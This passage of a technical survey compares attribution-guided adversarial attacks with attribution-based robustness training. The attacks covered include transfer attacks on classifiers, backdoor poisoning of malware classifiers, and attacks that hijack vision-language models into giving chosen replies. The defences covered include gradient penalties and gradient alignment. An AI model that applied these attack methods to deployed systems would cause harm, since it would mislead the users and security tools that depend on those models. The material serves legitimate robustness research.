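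Whether that ranking helps the attacker depends on which other class's score decreases. If the entire decrease is in the predicted class, feature 2 closes the gap between the predicted class and the target by 4 per unit, compared with 3.1 for feature 1, so the adversarial score correctly ranks feature 2 higher. If the entire decrease is in a class that was never close to being predicted, feature 2 closes the gap by only 1 per unit and feature 1 by 3. DeepFool avoids this problem by using the difference between two class scores.

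The other classes affect the ranking separately from the target only because the attack differentiates the scores before the softmax. Softmax probabilities add up to one, so when the target's probability rises, the total probability of the other classes falls by the same amount, and $b_i = -a_i$. The adversarial score would then be $a_i^2$ wherever $a_i$ is positive, which ranks those features exactly as a saliency map of the target's probability does. Papernot and colleagues avoided the softmax because it made the derivatives extreme.

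The map contains some information about what the network associates with a class. When the attack started from an all-black image, it produced recognisable digits for 0, 2, 3 and 5. The researchers also used the share of pixels or pairs that score zero to predict how hard an image would be to attack. On average, the prediction matched the difficulty of turning one class into another. It is a rough guide for a single image because it counts features but ignores the size of their effects.

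### Words and malware

An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, so attacks on text classifiers often begin by choosing which words to replace. A common method ranks the words by their leave-one-out scores, which take one query per word, and then replaces them in that order with near-synonyms until the label changes. This method needs only the classifier's outputs and uses far fewer queries than trying every combination. A review of 20 words with ten possible substitutes for each has $11^{20}$ versions, but ranking the words takes about 20 queries and going down the list once takes at most 200 more.

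The ranking measures how much each word contributes to the prediction, but an attacker needs to know how replacing a word would change that prediction. The word "dull" may account for most of a negative prediction, yet all its synonyms may be just as negative. A less important word can be a better target if it has a synonym that the classifier handles badly.

Attributions can also guide an attack on the training data. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi et al., 2021) considers an attacker who contributes harmless files to the data that a security company collects. The files share an unusual combination of feature values, which the classifier learns to associate with harmless software. Malware with the same combination can later pass as harmless. The attacker uses SHAP values to find features that strongly influence the classifier, but can use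 only those that can be changed without breaking the malware.

The attacker acts before training, so this is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Unlike the Jacobian, which describes one prediction, the attributions summarise what a model relies on across many files, as SAGE does.

### Disrupting features inside a network

Perturbations often fail when an attacker moves them to another model. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, blame overfitting to the source model, the one on which the attacker computes the perturbation. They assume that networks trained for the same task share features of the object, while each network also has noisy features of its own. Their Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) tries to disrupt the shared features:

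1. Choose a middle layer of the source model, with activations $y_j(x)$.
2. Make copies of the image with random pixels blanked out.
3. For each copy, compute the gradient of the true class's score with respect to the activations. Average these gradients to get a weight $w_j$ for each activation.
4. Perturb the image, within an $L_\infty$ limit, to make $\sum_j w_j\, y_j$ as small as possible.

The attack suppresses activations with positive weights, which support the correct label, and strengthens those with negative weights, which count against it. Apart from the averaging, $w_j\, y_j$ is gradient times input for a hidden layer. The attack masks pixels at random because features of the object should survive the loss of a few pixels, while noisy features specific to the source model should fluctuate and cancel out in the average.

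The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps. The table gives success rates for attacks computed on Inception-v3. The momentum attack is an iterative gradient sign attack that keeps a running average of past gradients.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | 100.0% | 41.6% | 29.7% | 38.6% |
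| Distorting the middle layer without weights | 90.2% | 60.3% | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| Random resizing and patch-shaped noise | 98.1% | 70.5% | 56.3% | 57.7% |
| FIA | 98.3% | 83.5% | 64.9% | 71.4% |

FIA doubled the momentum attack's success rate on Inception-v4, and its success rate on the source model was only 1.7 percentage points lower. This would be expected if FIA relies less on details specific to the source model. Distorting the middle layer without FIA's weights helped on Inception-v4, which is closely related to the source model, but hardly helped on the other two networks. So FIA's weights seem to matter, not just its choice of layer.

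However, the momentum attack is a weak baseline. Random resizing with patch-shaped noise uses no attribution and still reached 70.5% on Inception-v4. The source model also matters a lot. The momentum attack computed on VGG-16 reached 81.1% on Inception-v4, almost as high as FIA computed on Inception-v3.

### Neuron attribution

A gradient can miss a feature's effect where the score is flat, and FIA's weights are gradients. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, therefore extended Integrated Gradients to hidden neurons. As the image brightens from a black baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, the credit due to neuron $j$ is

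$$A_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{d y_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

These scores satisfy completeness: across a layer, they add up to $S(x) - S(x')$. But they need a separate gradient for every neuron, which could mean nearly a million gradients for each step along the path. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) assumes that the two factors in the integral are uncorrelated along the path, which gives

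$$A_j \approx \big(y_j(x) - y_j(x')\big)\, w_j, \qquad w_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial y_j}\, d\alpha.$$

Now one gradient per step is enough for the whole layer, but the approximation can break completeness. If $y = x^2$ and $S = y^2$, the output $S$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The exact score is 1, but the approximate score is $2/3$, the average of $\partial S / \partial y$ along the path.

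NAA then perturbs the image to reduce $\sum_j (y_j - y_j(x'))\, w_j$. The term with the baseline activation $y_j(x')$ stays constant as the attacker alters the image, so this is the same as reducing $\sum_j w_j\, y_j$, FIA's objective. The attacks differ mainly in how they average the gradient. FIA averages over masked copies of the image, while NAA averages over dimmed copies, and its implementation follows SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies. Completeness, the reason for using Integrated Gradients, has no direct role in the attack.

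In tests by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, NAA beat FIA by an average of about 3 percentage points on other ordinary networks and by 10.5 on adversarially trained ones. However, the measurements vary between papers. For attacks from Inception-v3 on one adversarially trained network, NAA reached 50.5% and FIA 36.1%. The original FIA paper had reported 43.9% for FIA on the same pair of networks, with different images and settings. The two FIA results differ by 7.8 points, more than half of NAA's 14.4-point lead in this test.

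*DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the straight path with one that follows an attack and adds random noise at each step. This raised attack success on adversarially trained networks by a further 7.1% on average. The comparison does not show whether the gain came from a more accurate attribution or from gradients at more varied points.

### Integrated Gradients as a direction of attack

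Attackers can also apply Integrated Gradients directly to the pixels. Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, use the step

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{IG}(x)\big),$$

where IG is the attribution for the correct class. Most of the attribution disappears when the attack takes the sign. With a black baseline, each score is the pixel's brightness multiplied by its average gradient along the path. Brightness is never negative, so the sign comes from the average gradient alone. Huang and Kong point out that this amounts to adding up gradients over copies of the image at different brightness levels.

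They also tried a path with random noise at each point. With ResNet-50 as the source, a limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel, and 30 points on each path, the straight path fooled five other networks 52.13% of the time on average, and the noisy path 79.83%. The noisy path transferred much better even though its signs agreed with the source model's plain gradient at only 58% of pixels, closer to chance than the 68% for the straight path. A method without attribution, which skips some of the network's non-linear functions during backpropagation, also did better than the straight path, reaching 75.33%.

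When the baseline is not black, an attribution can have the wrong sign for an attack that aims to lower the score. Suppose the score is $2x$ for a single pixel with brightness 0.4. With a black baseline, the attribution is 0.8, so the attack darkens the pixel and the score falls. With a white baseline, it is $2 \times (0.4 - 1) = -1.2$, so the attack brightens the pixel and the score rises. Both attributions are correct, because the pixel contributes positively relative to black and negatively relative to white.

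In *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested an existing attack based on Integrated Gradients with different baselines. With a black baseline, the attack always fooled ResNet-18, the network used to generate the adversarial examples, and its success rate averaged 50.8% against other networks and defences. With several arbitrary baselines, the success rate fell to 18.6% on ResNet-18 and 13.6% elsewhere. The researchers argue that an explanation depends mainly on the size of the product of gradient and path, whereas an attack depends more on the sign of the gradient.

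Their own attack, MuMoDIG, uses only baselines that are no brighter than the image at any pixel. It also randomly transforms the image, for example by resizing it, and discards any path that would reverse a sign. Its average success rate was 73.9%.

### Attribution or averaging

All these attacks combine an attribution with an average over altered copies of the image, so either could explain their success. Ren and colleagues provide the most useful evidence. They started with a version of their attack that had one point on the integration path, one baseline and one transformation, then increased each number separately. Average success on seven other networks was:

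| What they increased | 1 | 6 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the integration path | 59.2% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| Baselines | 59.2% | 69.8% | 75.0% |
| Random transformations | 59.2% | 74.2% | 82.8% |

Adding points to the path helped least, although it makes the integral more accurate and so should help most if the quality of the attribution drives the attack. Ren and colleagues explain that the points differ only in brightness, so their gradients are very similar and do little to prevent overfitting. With six copies in total, the best arrangement used six transformations and a single point on each path, which reduces each integral to one gradient multiplied by the pixel's distance from the baseline.

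Their comparison with attacks that use no attribution supports the same conclusion. Three such attacks, which average or transform in other ways, had higher average success than the existing Integrated Gradients attack for each of six source networks. MuMoDIG beat these three attacks for five of the six networks.

The evidence for FIA is less clear. Its ablation compared distorting the middle layer without weights, with weights from the original image's gradient, and with averaged weights. The averaged weights performed best by a large margin in every case, so attribution without averaging is not enough. The ablation did not test the same averaging without a weighted middle layer, which would have isolated the value of the attribution. NAA's ablations leave the same question open, because success rose with the number of steps along the path, and more steps improve both the integral and the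 average.

Averaging seems to be the main reason these attacks transfer, at least for those based on Integrated Gradients. Weighting hidden features probably helps too, because distorting them without weights had so little effect on unrelated networks. The papers on FIA, NAA and MuMoDIG all show attribution maps shifting from the object to the background after an attack, but this doesn't establish why the attacks transfer, since a map could also shift because the prediction has changed.

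The idea that models share object features has some independent support. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks made on adversarially trained models transfer better, and that these models' Integrated Gradients maps follow the object more closely. The paper suggests that these models rely on general features, so perturbations that damage those features also fool other models. However, the paper shows only example maps, and adversarial training changes a model in many other ways.

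Another result is evidence against concentrating only on important regions. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) describes an attack that also uses gradients from areas that get little attention in the source models. According to the paper, this reduces interference between gradients from different areas and has an advantage over simpler ways of combining them.

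Reported improvements in this field also need independent checks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, found that several newer gradient-based attacks did no better than an older one, and cited unfair comparisons as the cause. The best gradient-based attack in the benchmark samples points around the image to find a perturbation whose effect stays similar across them. This is again closer to averaging than to attribution.

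### Vision-language models in 2026

In a large vision-language model, an image encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, one for each small patch, and a language model uses them to answer questions about the picture. An attacker without access to the model can compute a perturbation on a public image encoder and hope that it transfers to the vision-language model.

In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) first tested whether the same image patches are important to different models. They compared the top 20% of patches in pairs of importance maps, dividing the number of shared patches by the number that appeared in either set. The score was 0.112 for the open model LLaVA and CLIP-L, a widely used image encoder. Two random selections would score about 0.111, so on this measure the assumption that models share important features does not hold for this pair.

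Maps of which patches match a written caption of the image agreed somewhat better with LLaVA, at 0.223. Blanking out the patches they marked also removed more of the important words from the model's descriptions than blanking out random patches did. The Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA) therefore concentrates its perturbation on the patches that match the caption. The table compares GDA on image description with the strongest earlier attack that the researchers tested. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded.

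| Model under attack | Strongest earlier attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3 | 31.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 64.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.5% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 81.7% |

The commercial models in the last three rows were no safer than the open ones in these tests, but they faced stronger attacks. Against these models, every method used three source encoders and random changes to the input. GDA still led, which suggests that choosing patches by attribution improves attacks beyond what averaging over encoders and input changes achieves.

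Part of that lead may come from a looser limit on the perturbation. GDA keeps the average limit per pixel at 8 of 255 brightness steps but allows larger changes in the patches it selects. With the default settings, if the map marked one quarter of the image evenly, pixels there could change by about 27 steps, compared with 8 under a uniform limit. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of choosing better locations from the effect of allowing larger changes there. GDA also uses a different loss, which separately targets the patches that match each noun phrase in the caption.

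Other attacks manipulate a model's attention weights, which are part of its computation and not an attribution. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used full access to InternVL-2.5 to alter a single image so that the model gave a chosen reply to unrelated questions 95.7% of the time, compared with 3.5% for PGD.

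## Training on attributions to make a model robust

Some defences add a term to the training loss that depends on the network's own gradients or attribution maps. Robust networks tend to have clearer maps, and training this way tests whether forcing a network to have better maps also makes it robust. Some interpretability researchers argue that interpretability and robustness support each other, and their main evidence comes from networks trained this way.

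The better maps might not be the cause of robustness, even if every such network were robust. The added term could also shrink the gradient, smooth the network or stop it from using a shortcut. Which of these effects it has depends largely on whether it controls the gradient's size, its direction, or its values on particular features.

### Penalising the size of the gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimise

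$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2.$$

Drucker and Le Cun introduced the input-gradient penalty in 1992 under the name double backpropagation. One backward pass computes the input gradient, and a second computes how to change the weights to shrink it.

The motivation is a bound on what an attacker can achieve. Let $S$ be the gap between the predicted class's score and a rival's, and let the perturbation $\delta$ have a $p$-norm of at most $\varepsilon$. To first order, the gap changes by $\delta \cdot \nabla S(x)$, and Hölder's inequality gives

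$$|\delta \cdot \nabla S(x)| \leq \varepsilon\, \|\nabla S(x)\|_q,$$

where the $q$-norm is the dual of the attacker's norm. If the gap is larger than the right-hand side, no allowed perturbation can change the label, provided that the first-order approximation is accurate. Applied to the loss, the same reasoning shows that an $L_\infty$ attacker can raise it to about $L + \varepsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1$. A gradient penalty is therefore an approximation to adversarial training that needs no adversarial examples.

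The approximation ignores curvature. If the slope of $S$ changes at a rate of at most $M$ near the input, an $L_2$ attacker can change the gap by up to $\tfrac12 M \varepsilon^2$ more than the bound allows. For example, with a single feature and the gap $S(x) = 1 - 100x^2$, the gradient at $x = 0$ is zero, yet any change larger than 0.1 flips the label.

A network's loss gradient can also shrink without its decision boundary moving. The earlier linear model, with weights 4, 1 and 0, had a score of 1.4 at one input. If the score is the log-odds of the positive class, the loss gradient there has length 0.82. Multiplying the weights and the bias by 20 leaves every predicted class unchanged, and the distance to the boundary is still 0.34. But the probability of the positive class is now almost 1, and the length of the loss gradient falls below $10^{-10}$. Misclassified training examples discourage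 this scaling, because it increases both their loss and its gradient.

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, photographed house numbers (SVHN) and letters in different typefaces (notMNIST). They measured accuracy under single-step attacks, including the fast gradient sign method. When the perturbations were large, the penalised networks resisted attacks transferred from other networks better than the alternatives did. Networks trained on fast gradient sign examples sometimes did slightly better when the perturbations were no larger than those used in their training. Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, and the examples that fooled these networks also fooled all the others.

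They also showed altered images to 11 people. For MNIST, people chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images altered to fool a penalised network, and for 2.0% of those altered to fool an ordinary one. For SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Attacks on the penalised networks had to make some images resemble the target, as Woods and colleagues also found for a robust network. But the penalised networks had more readable gradients than the adversarially trained ones and were not consistently more robust.

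### Telling robustness from gradient masking

The same study also tested defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier copy. The fast gradient sign method failed against it on MNIST and notMNIST because the loss gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, leaving the images unchanged. Perturbations generated using another network easily fooled the distilled network, as did a targeted version of the attack, which follows the gradient of the target class's loss. That gradient does not vanish when the network is confident in the original class.

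This is gradient masking, a particular danger for defences that train on gradients. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* notes that masking inflated the results of many proposed defences. The 2026 paper addresses this problem in its own tests by using AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. The set includes versions of PGD with different losses, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one that uses no gradients.

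Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, show that the choice of attack can change the measured robustness of even established defences. One CIFAR-10 network kept 62.03% accuracy under an untargeted attack but only 56.27% under the targeted version. Their ensemble, AutoAttack, is not adapted to the defence being tested, but this matters less for a gradient penalty, which changes the weights and adds nothing at test time for an attacker to work around.

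Researchers can also inspect the gradients directly. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a check that measures the gradient's length and then compares the slope it predicts in a random direction $v$ with the measured slope,

$$\frac{L(x + \eta v) - L(x - \eta v)}{2\eta},$$

for several small steps $\eta$. On a defended vision transformer, the median length was 1.67 and the two slopes nearly always agreed closely. Both parts of the check are necessary. In the linear model scaled up by 20, the predicted and measured slopes would agree because both are almost zero, so only the gradient's length would reveal the problem. Even a network that passes both parts may have a loss surface that misleads an attack over longer distances.

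### Gradient penalties on modern networks

For years, gradient penalties did much worse than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, closed most of the gap on ImageNet. They trained a Swin transformer on clean images and penalised $\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, the norm that follows from the first-order bound for $L_\infty$ attacks. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 4/255, the network had 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. The two robust networks had similar clean accuracy, at 77.78% and 77.20%, and training with the penalty took about 60% as much computation as adversarial training.

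The earlier failures seem to come largely from the ReLU. The input gradient of a ReLU network jumps as the input moves between linear regions, and the derivatives used in training do not capture these jumps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELUs, which are smooth. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 6.82% to 30.00% for the model trained with the gradient penalty, but only from 31.60% to 32.64% for the one trained adversarially.

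Their checks make gradient masking an unlikely explanation:

- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's iterative attacks raised their success by only 0.02 percentage points.
- Adding more losses and another boundary attack raised it by 0.08 points.
- PGD examples transferred from the adversarially trained network left accuracy at 63.59%, compared with about 54% for PGD examples made on the penalised network itself. Masking would tend to produce the opposite order.
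- Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the allowed perturbation grew.

Although the penalty constrains the gradient only at clean images, it reduced the average curvature of the loss by about as much as adversarial training did. The penalised network's gradient and curvature grew faster than the adversarially trained network's further from the clean image in the direction of an attack. The first-order bound should begin to fail there, and this probably accounts for some of the remaining gap in robustness.

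### Aligning gradients with reference directions

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, asked directly whether better gradients make a network robust. Instead of shrinking the gradient, they trained it to point in a chosen direction. For each training image $x$ and every class $t$, they supplied a reference direction $g(x, t)$ and minimised

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_t \left(1 - \frac{\nabla_x S_t(x) \cdot g(x,t)}{\|\nabla_x S_t(x)\|_2\, \|g(x,t)\|_2}\right).$$

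The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the reference. Each term is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions, whatever the gradient's length.

In a linear model, aligning the gradient with a reference can produce robustness without shrinking the gradient. Suppose two classes have average images $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. At the input $(1, 0)$, the reference for the other class is the step to its average image, $(-2, 0)$. A classifier without a bias and with weights $(1, 3)$ has the gradient $(-1, -3)$ for the other class, so its cosine with the reference is 0.32 and the loss is 0.68. Changing the weights to $(1, 0)$ reduces the loss to zero and increases the distance to the boundary from 0.32 to 1. Weights of $(100, 0)$ give the same loss and distance, because the boundary depends only on the direction of the weights. In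 a deep network, a low loss doesn't guarantee robustness, because the loss applies only at the training images and the boundary can bend between them.

Nobody knows the correct gradients for real photographs, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest references point from the image to a representative of the class: one arbitrary training image, the average of the class's training images, or the class's nearest neighbour to $x$. Their most principled source was a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. It estimates the two terms on the right of

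$$\nabla \log p(t \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid t) - \nabla \log p(x),$$

which is the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier in the account by Srinivas and colleagues. The estimates are for noisy images. With too much noise they have little to do with the particular image, and with too little the two terms almost cancel, so Ganz and colleagues used medium levels.

In a two-dimensional test where all the data lay along a line, the network trained with nearest-neighbour references kept 75.5% accuracy under PGD, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero. The references point along the line, so the loss discourages gradients perpendicular to it, which an attacker could otherwise use to move inputs off the line.

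On CIFAR-10, they tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with AutoAttack:

| Network and training | Clean | $L_2$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $L_\infty$, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| ResNet-18, nearest neighbours | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| ResNet-18, diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
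| ResNet-18, $L_2$ adversarial training | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| ResNet-18, $L_\infty$ adversarial training | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Transformer, diffusion model | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
| Transformer, $L_2$ adversarial training | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |
| Transformer, $L_\infty$ adversarial training | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

Even the crude class averages made the ResNet-18 substantially more robust to $L_2$ attacks. Diffusion references came within about five points of $L_2$ adversarial training, but adversarial training on $L_\infty$ attacks remained clearly better against those attacks. On the transformer, alignment beat $L_2$ adversarial training by 18 points under $L_2$ attacks. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, alignment was ahead by nearly 20 points. Adversarial training needs a lot of data and did badly in both cases even on clean images, which partly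 explains these gaps.

Ganz and colleagues then added the alignment loss to two kinds of adversarial training. The second, TRADES, penalises the difference between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

| Method | Attack used in training | Attack not used in training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ adversarial training | +0.91 | +3.89 | −1.25 |
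| $L_\infty$ TRADES | +2.24 | +5.25 | +1.55 |

The headline gains of up to 2.24 and 5.25 points were therefore both for TRADES. Even after its gain, TRADES kept only 45.78% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks. Seven of the ten defences in one of Croce and Hein's 2020 tables kept more than 49% under a strong targeted attack with the same limit. The networks and training data differ between these results, but the gains may not carry over to a stronger defence.

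A related defence aligns input gradients with the internal features of several layers. *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) reports that this defence beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.2% under APGD, one of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, and that DeepFool needed perturbations 20 to 30 times larger. These attacks all follow gradients, which the defence alters, so the results need to be confirmed with transfer attacks or gradient-free attacks. The DeepFool result is especially weak evidence, because a misleading gradient can lead that attack to a large perturbation even when a small one would work.

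### Direction, size or smoothness

The alignment loss ignores the gradient's length, but training with it can still change the length. Making gradients point towards another class may also make them vary less from place to place, and this smoothness, rather than the alignment itself, could protect the network. In the study by Ganz and colleagues, increasing $\lambda$ made the networks both more aligned and more robust, but this would be expected whether the robustness came from alignment or from a side effect.

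When the reference gradients come from a diffusion model, some of the robustness may be due to that model's training. The classifier never trains on perturbed images, but these gradients describe data blurred with noise, so they resemble the gradients of a smoothed classifier. The diffusion model's training can't explain the results with class averages, which involve no noise.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used an even simpler reference, an edge map, which has large values where the image changes sharply. They trained each class gradient to point in the same direction as the edge map. On ImageNet this gave 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, far above zero but below the 51.58% from penalising gradient size. They call this result significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

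Several of their other results count against so direct a link:

- The correlation between the saliency map and the edges was about 0.61 after edge training and 0.56 after adversarial training. The network whose maps followed edges more closely was much less robust.
- Penalising only the gradient's size also raised this correlation, from −0.45 in an ordinary network to 0.56. Direction and size changed together even though the penalty concerned only size.
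- Training the saliency map itself to match the edges succeeded but produced no robustness. The map records absolute values, and the network met the target with gradients whose signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel.

The last result is the clearest answer to the causal question, because the maps improved by the chosen measure and the network stayed vulnerable. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that edge alignment is sufficient for robustness. The reference is the same for every class, so a network could match it by adding the same function to every class score, which, as before, would not change any prediction. Training evidently produced a different solution, perhaps because a smoother network was easier to learn.

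Training on gradients can make a network robust, and tests with AutoAttack confirm this for both the size and the direction of the gradients. There is much weaker evidence that the appearance of the attribution map causes the robustness.

### Penalising the use of irrelevant features

People can also mark the features that a model should not use, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a loss for this in 2017 under the name "right for the right reasons":

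$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, \|m \odot \nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2 + \beta \|\theta\|_2^2.$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, and the mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for relevant ones. $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature, so the penalty affects only the gradients on irrelevant features. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the penalty is on the size of the entire gradient. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) develops both versions, the first to control which features a model relies on and the second to resist attacks.

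The masked version has the same weakness as the full one, because a gradient that is small at the training image may be large nearby. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest masked gradient within a region around the image:

$$\max_{\|\xi\| \leq \varepsilon} \big\|m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi)\big\|_2.$$

If this maximum is $\delta^*$, then changing the irrelevant features by a total distance of $\varepsilon$ can change the output by at most $\delta^* \varepsilon$, because the change in output is the slope added up along the path. Ghitu and colleagues derive a slightly looser bound. The guarantee now accounts for curvature, but it covers only changes to the marked features.

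Computing the exact maximum is intractable, so training used random samples, a PGD-style search or interval bounds instead. Sampling and searching can miss the worst case. Interval bounds track the range of possible values through the network and give a true upper limit, though usually a loose one.

They tested the method on data with shortcuts and measured accuracy on the worst group of examples, typically those for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer:

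| Dataset | Ordinary training | Right for the right reasons | Ghitu and colleagues, interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST (digits with an added shortcut) | 22.39% | 85.43% | 94.70% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 51.66% | 63.00% | 71.52% |
| Plant images | 52.53% | 64.80% | 82.25% |

On ISIC, random sampling did better still, at 78.15%. The method also worked when only a fifth of the training examples had masks.

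The work above concerns robustness to spurious cues rather than to adversarial perturbations. A model can have one kind of robustness and entirely lack the other. In the earlier two-number example, if an annotator marks the robust feature $x_1$ as irrelevant, the loss trains a model that uses only the non-robust $x_2$. That model stays right when the shortcut $x_1$ changes but is always wrong under attack. Adversarial training would make the model rely on $x_1$, even if $x_1$ were a hospital tag, because small perturbations cannot reverse it.

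### Explanation-guided defences against attacks

Two methods from 2026 apply the idea to adversarial attacks. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME instead of human annotators to find the features to suppress. Their method works in rounds:

1. Compute LIME scores and input gradients for the current network.
2. Flag features that have a high score or a large gradient without being important to a reference ResNet-50, and features whose LIME scores vary a lot when the input changes slightly.
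3. Mask the flagged features in the training images, and penalise the network's gradients on them.
4. Retrain with fast gradient sign examples included, then repeat.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a PGD attack with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ rose from 44.06% to 71.41%. Under the fast gradient sign method with $\varepsilon = 0.03$, it rose from 21.95% to 50.05%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ rose from 23.06% to 41.96%.

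The fourth step makes these gains hard to attribute to LIME. Only the refined network was trained on adversarial examples, so the comparison should include a network trained on the same examples without LIME. The attacks are also weak. A network trained on single-step examples can learn to defeat only single-step attacks. In a test by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, one such network kept 52% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method but 9.78% under PGD. Five of the defences in Croce and Hein's table kept more than 52% on CIFAR-10 under a much stronger attack at a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03.

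In the LIME study, the refined network averaged 84.81% under PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on images already damaged by noise, blur or weather effects, compared with 71.41% on undamaged images. The baseline was also more accurate on the damaged images. Damage should make the task harder, so the two tests probably used different training or settings.

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs, but they treat the remaining gradients on flagged features as zero. The fast gradient sign method works because many small gradients like these can add up.

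In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine PGD training with several losses on Grad-CAM maps, including one that keeps the map stable under attack and one that trains it to match a reference mask. To avoid the cost of human annotation, they use a greyscale copy of the image as the mask. They argue that this copy captures contrast and object boundaries, but it also rewards the network for attending to anything bright, including the snow behind an animal.

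They trained ResNet-50 networks on VLCS, a set of photographs from four sources, and on Terra Incognita, wildlife pictures from four camera traps. The table shows accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ on four of the eight subsets:

| Subset | Ordinary training | Best competing method | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.51% | 77.43% | 98.23% |
| LabelMe | 4.24% | 7.31% | 55.66% |
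| Location 38 | 9.82% | 41.93% | 54.52% |
| Location 46 | 3.61% | 3.83% | 42.40% |

The differences are large, but the comparison omits plain PGD adversarial training. The competing methods include a gradient-size penalty, several explanation-based methods, and a form of adversarial training meant for generalising to new domains. That last method scored 0.93% on LabelMe, lower than ordinary training, so it is a poor substitute for plain PGD training. The new method also penalises the difference between outputs on clean and PGD images, as TRADES does, and this penalty alone might account for most of the gain. Chen and colleagues report that removing any of the losses harmed either robustness or explanation quality, but this does not show how much the explanation losses add to robustness.

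They also tried three other attacks, but none of the four was AutoAttack. Their theory assumes the explanation is the input gradient, but the method uses Grad-CAM, so the guarantee does not cover the trained networks.

Neither method's results can be compared directly with those of the best adversarially trained models of 2026, because the attacks and baselines are too different. The closest fair comparison is still on ImageNet, where the best gradient-size penalty reached 52.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. An adversarially trained network of the same size reached about 56%, and a larger one reached 59.56%. Those adversarial training recipes date from 2023, so the gap to the best models of 2026 is unlikely to be smaller.

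The explanation scores of Chen and colleagues are mixed evidence for the idea that interpretability and robustness support each other. Their sufficiency score measures how much confidence the network loses when it sees only the region its map highlights, so lower is better. Robustness rose on all eight subsets, but sufficiency was worse than with ordinary training on seven of them. On Location 46, for example, the loss of confidence grew from 15.02 to 52.12 points. A second score measures the loss of confidence when the highlighted region is removed, so higher is better, and it improved on seven of the eight. The robust networks usually relied more on the highlighted regions, but also more on the rest of the image.

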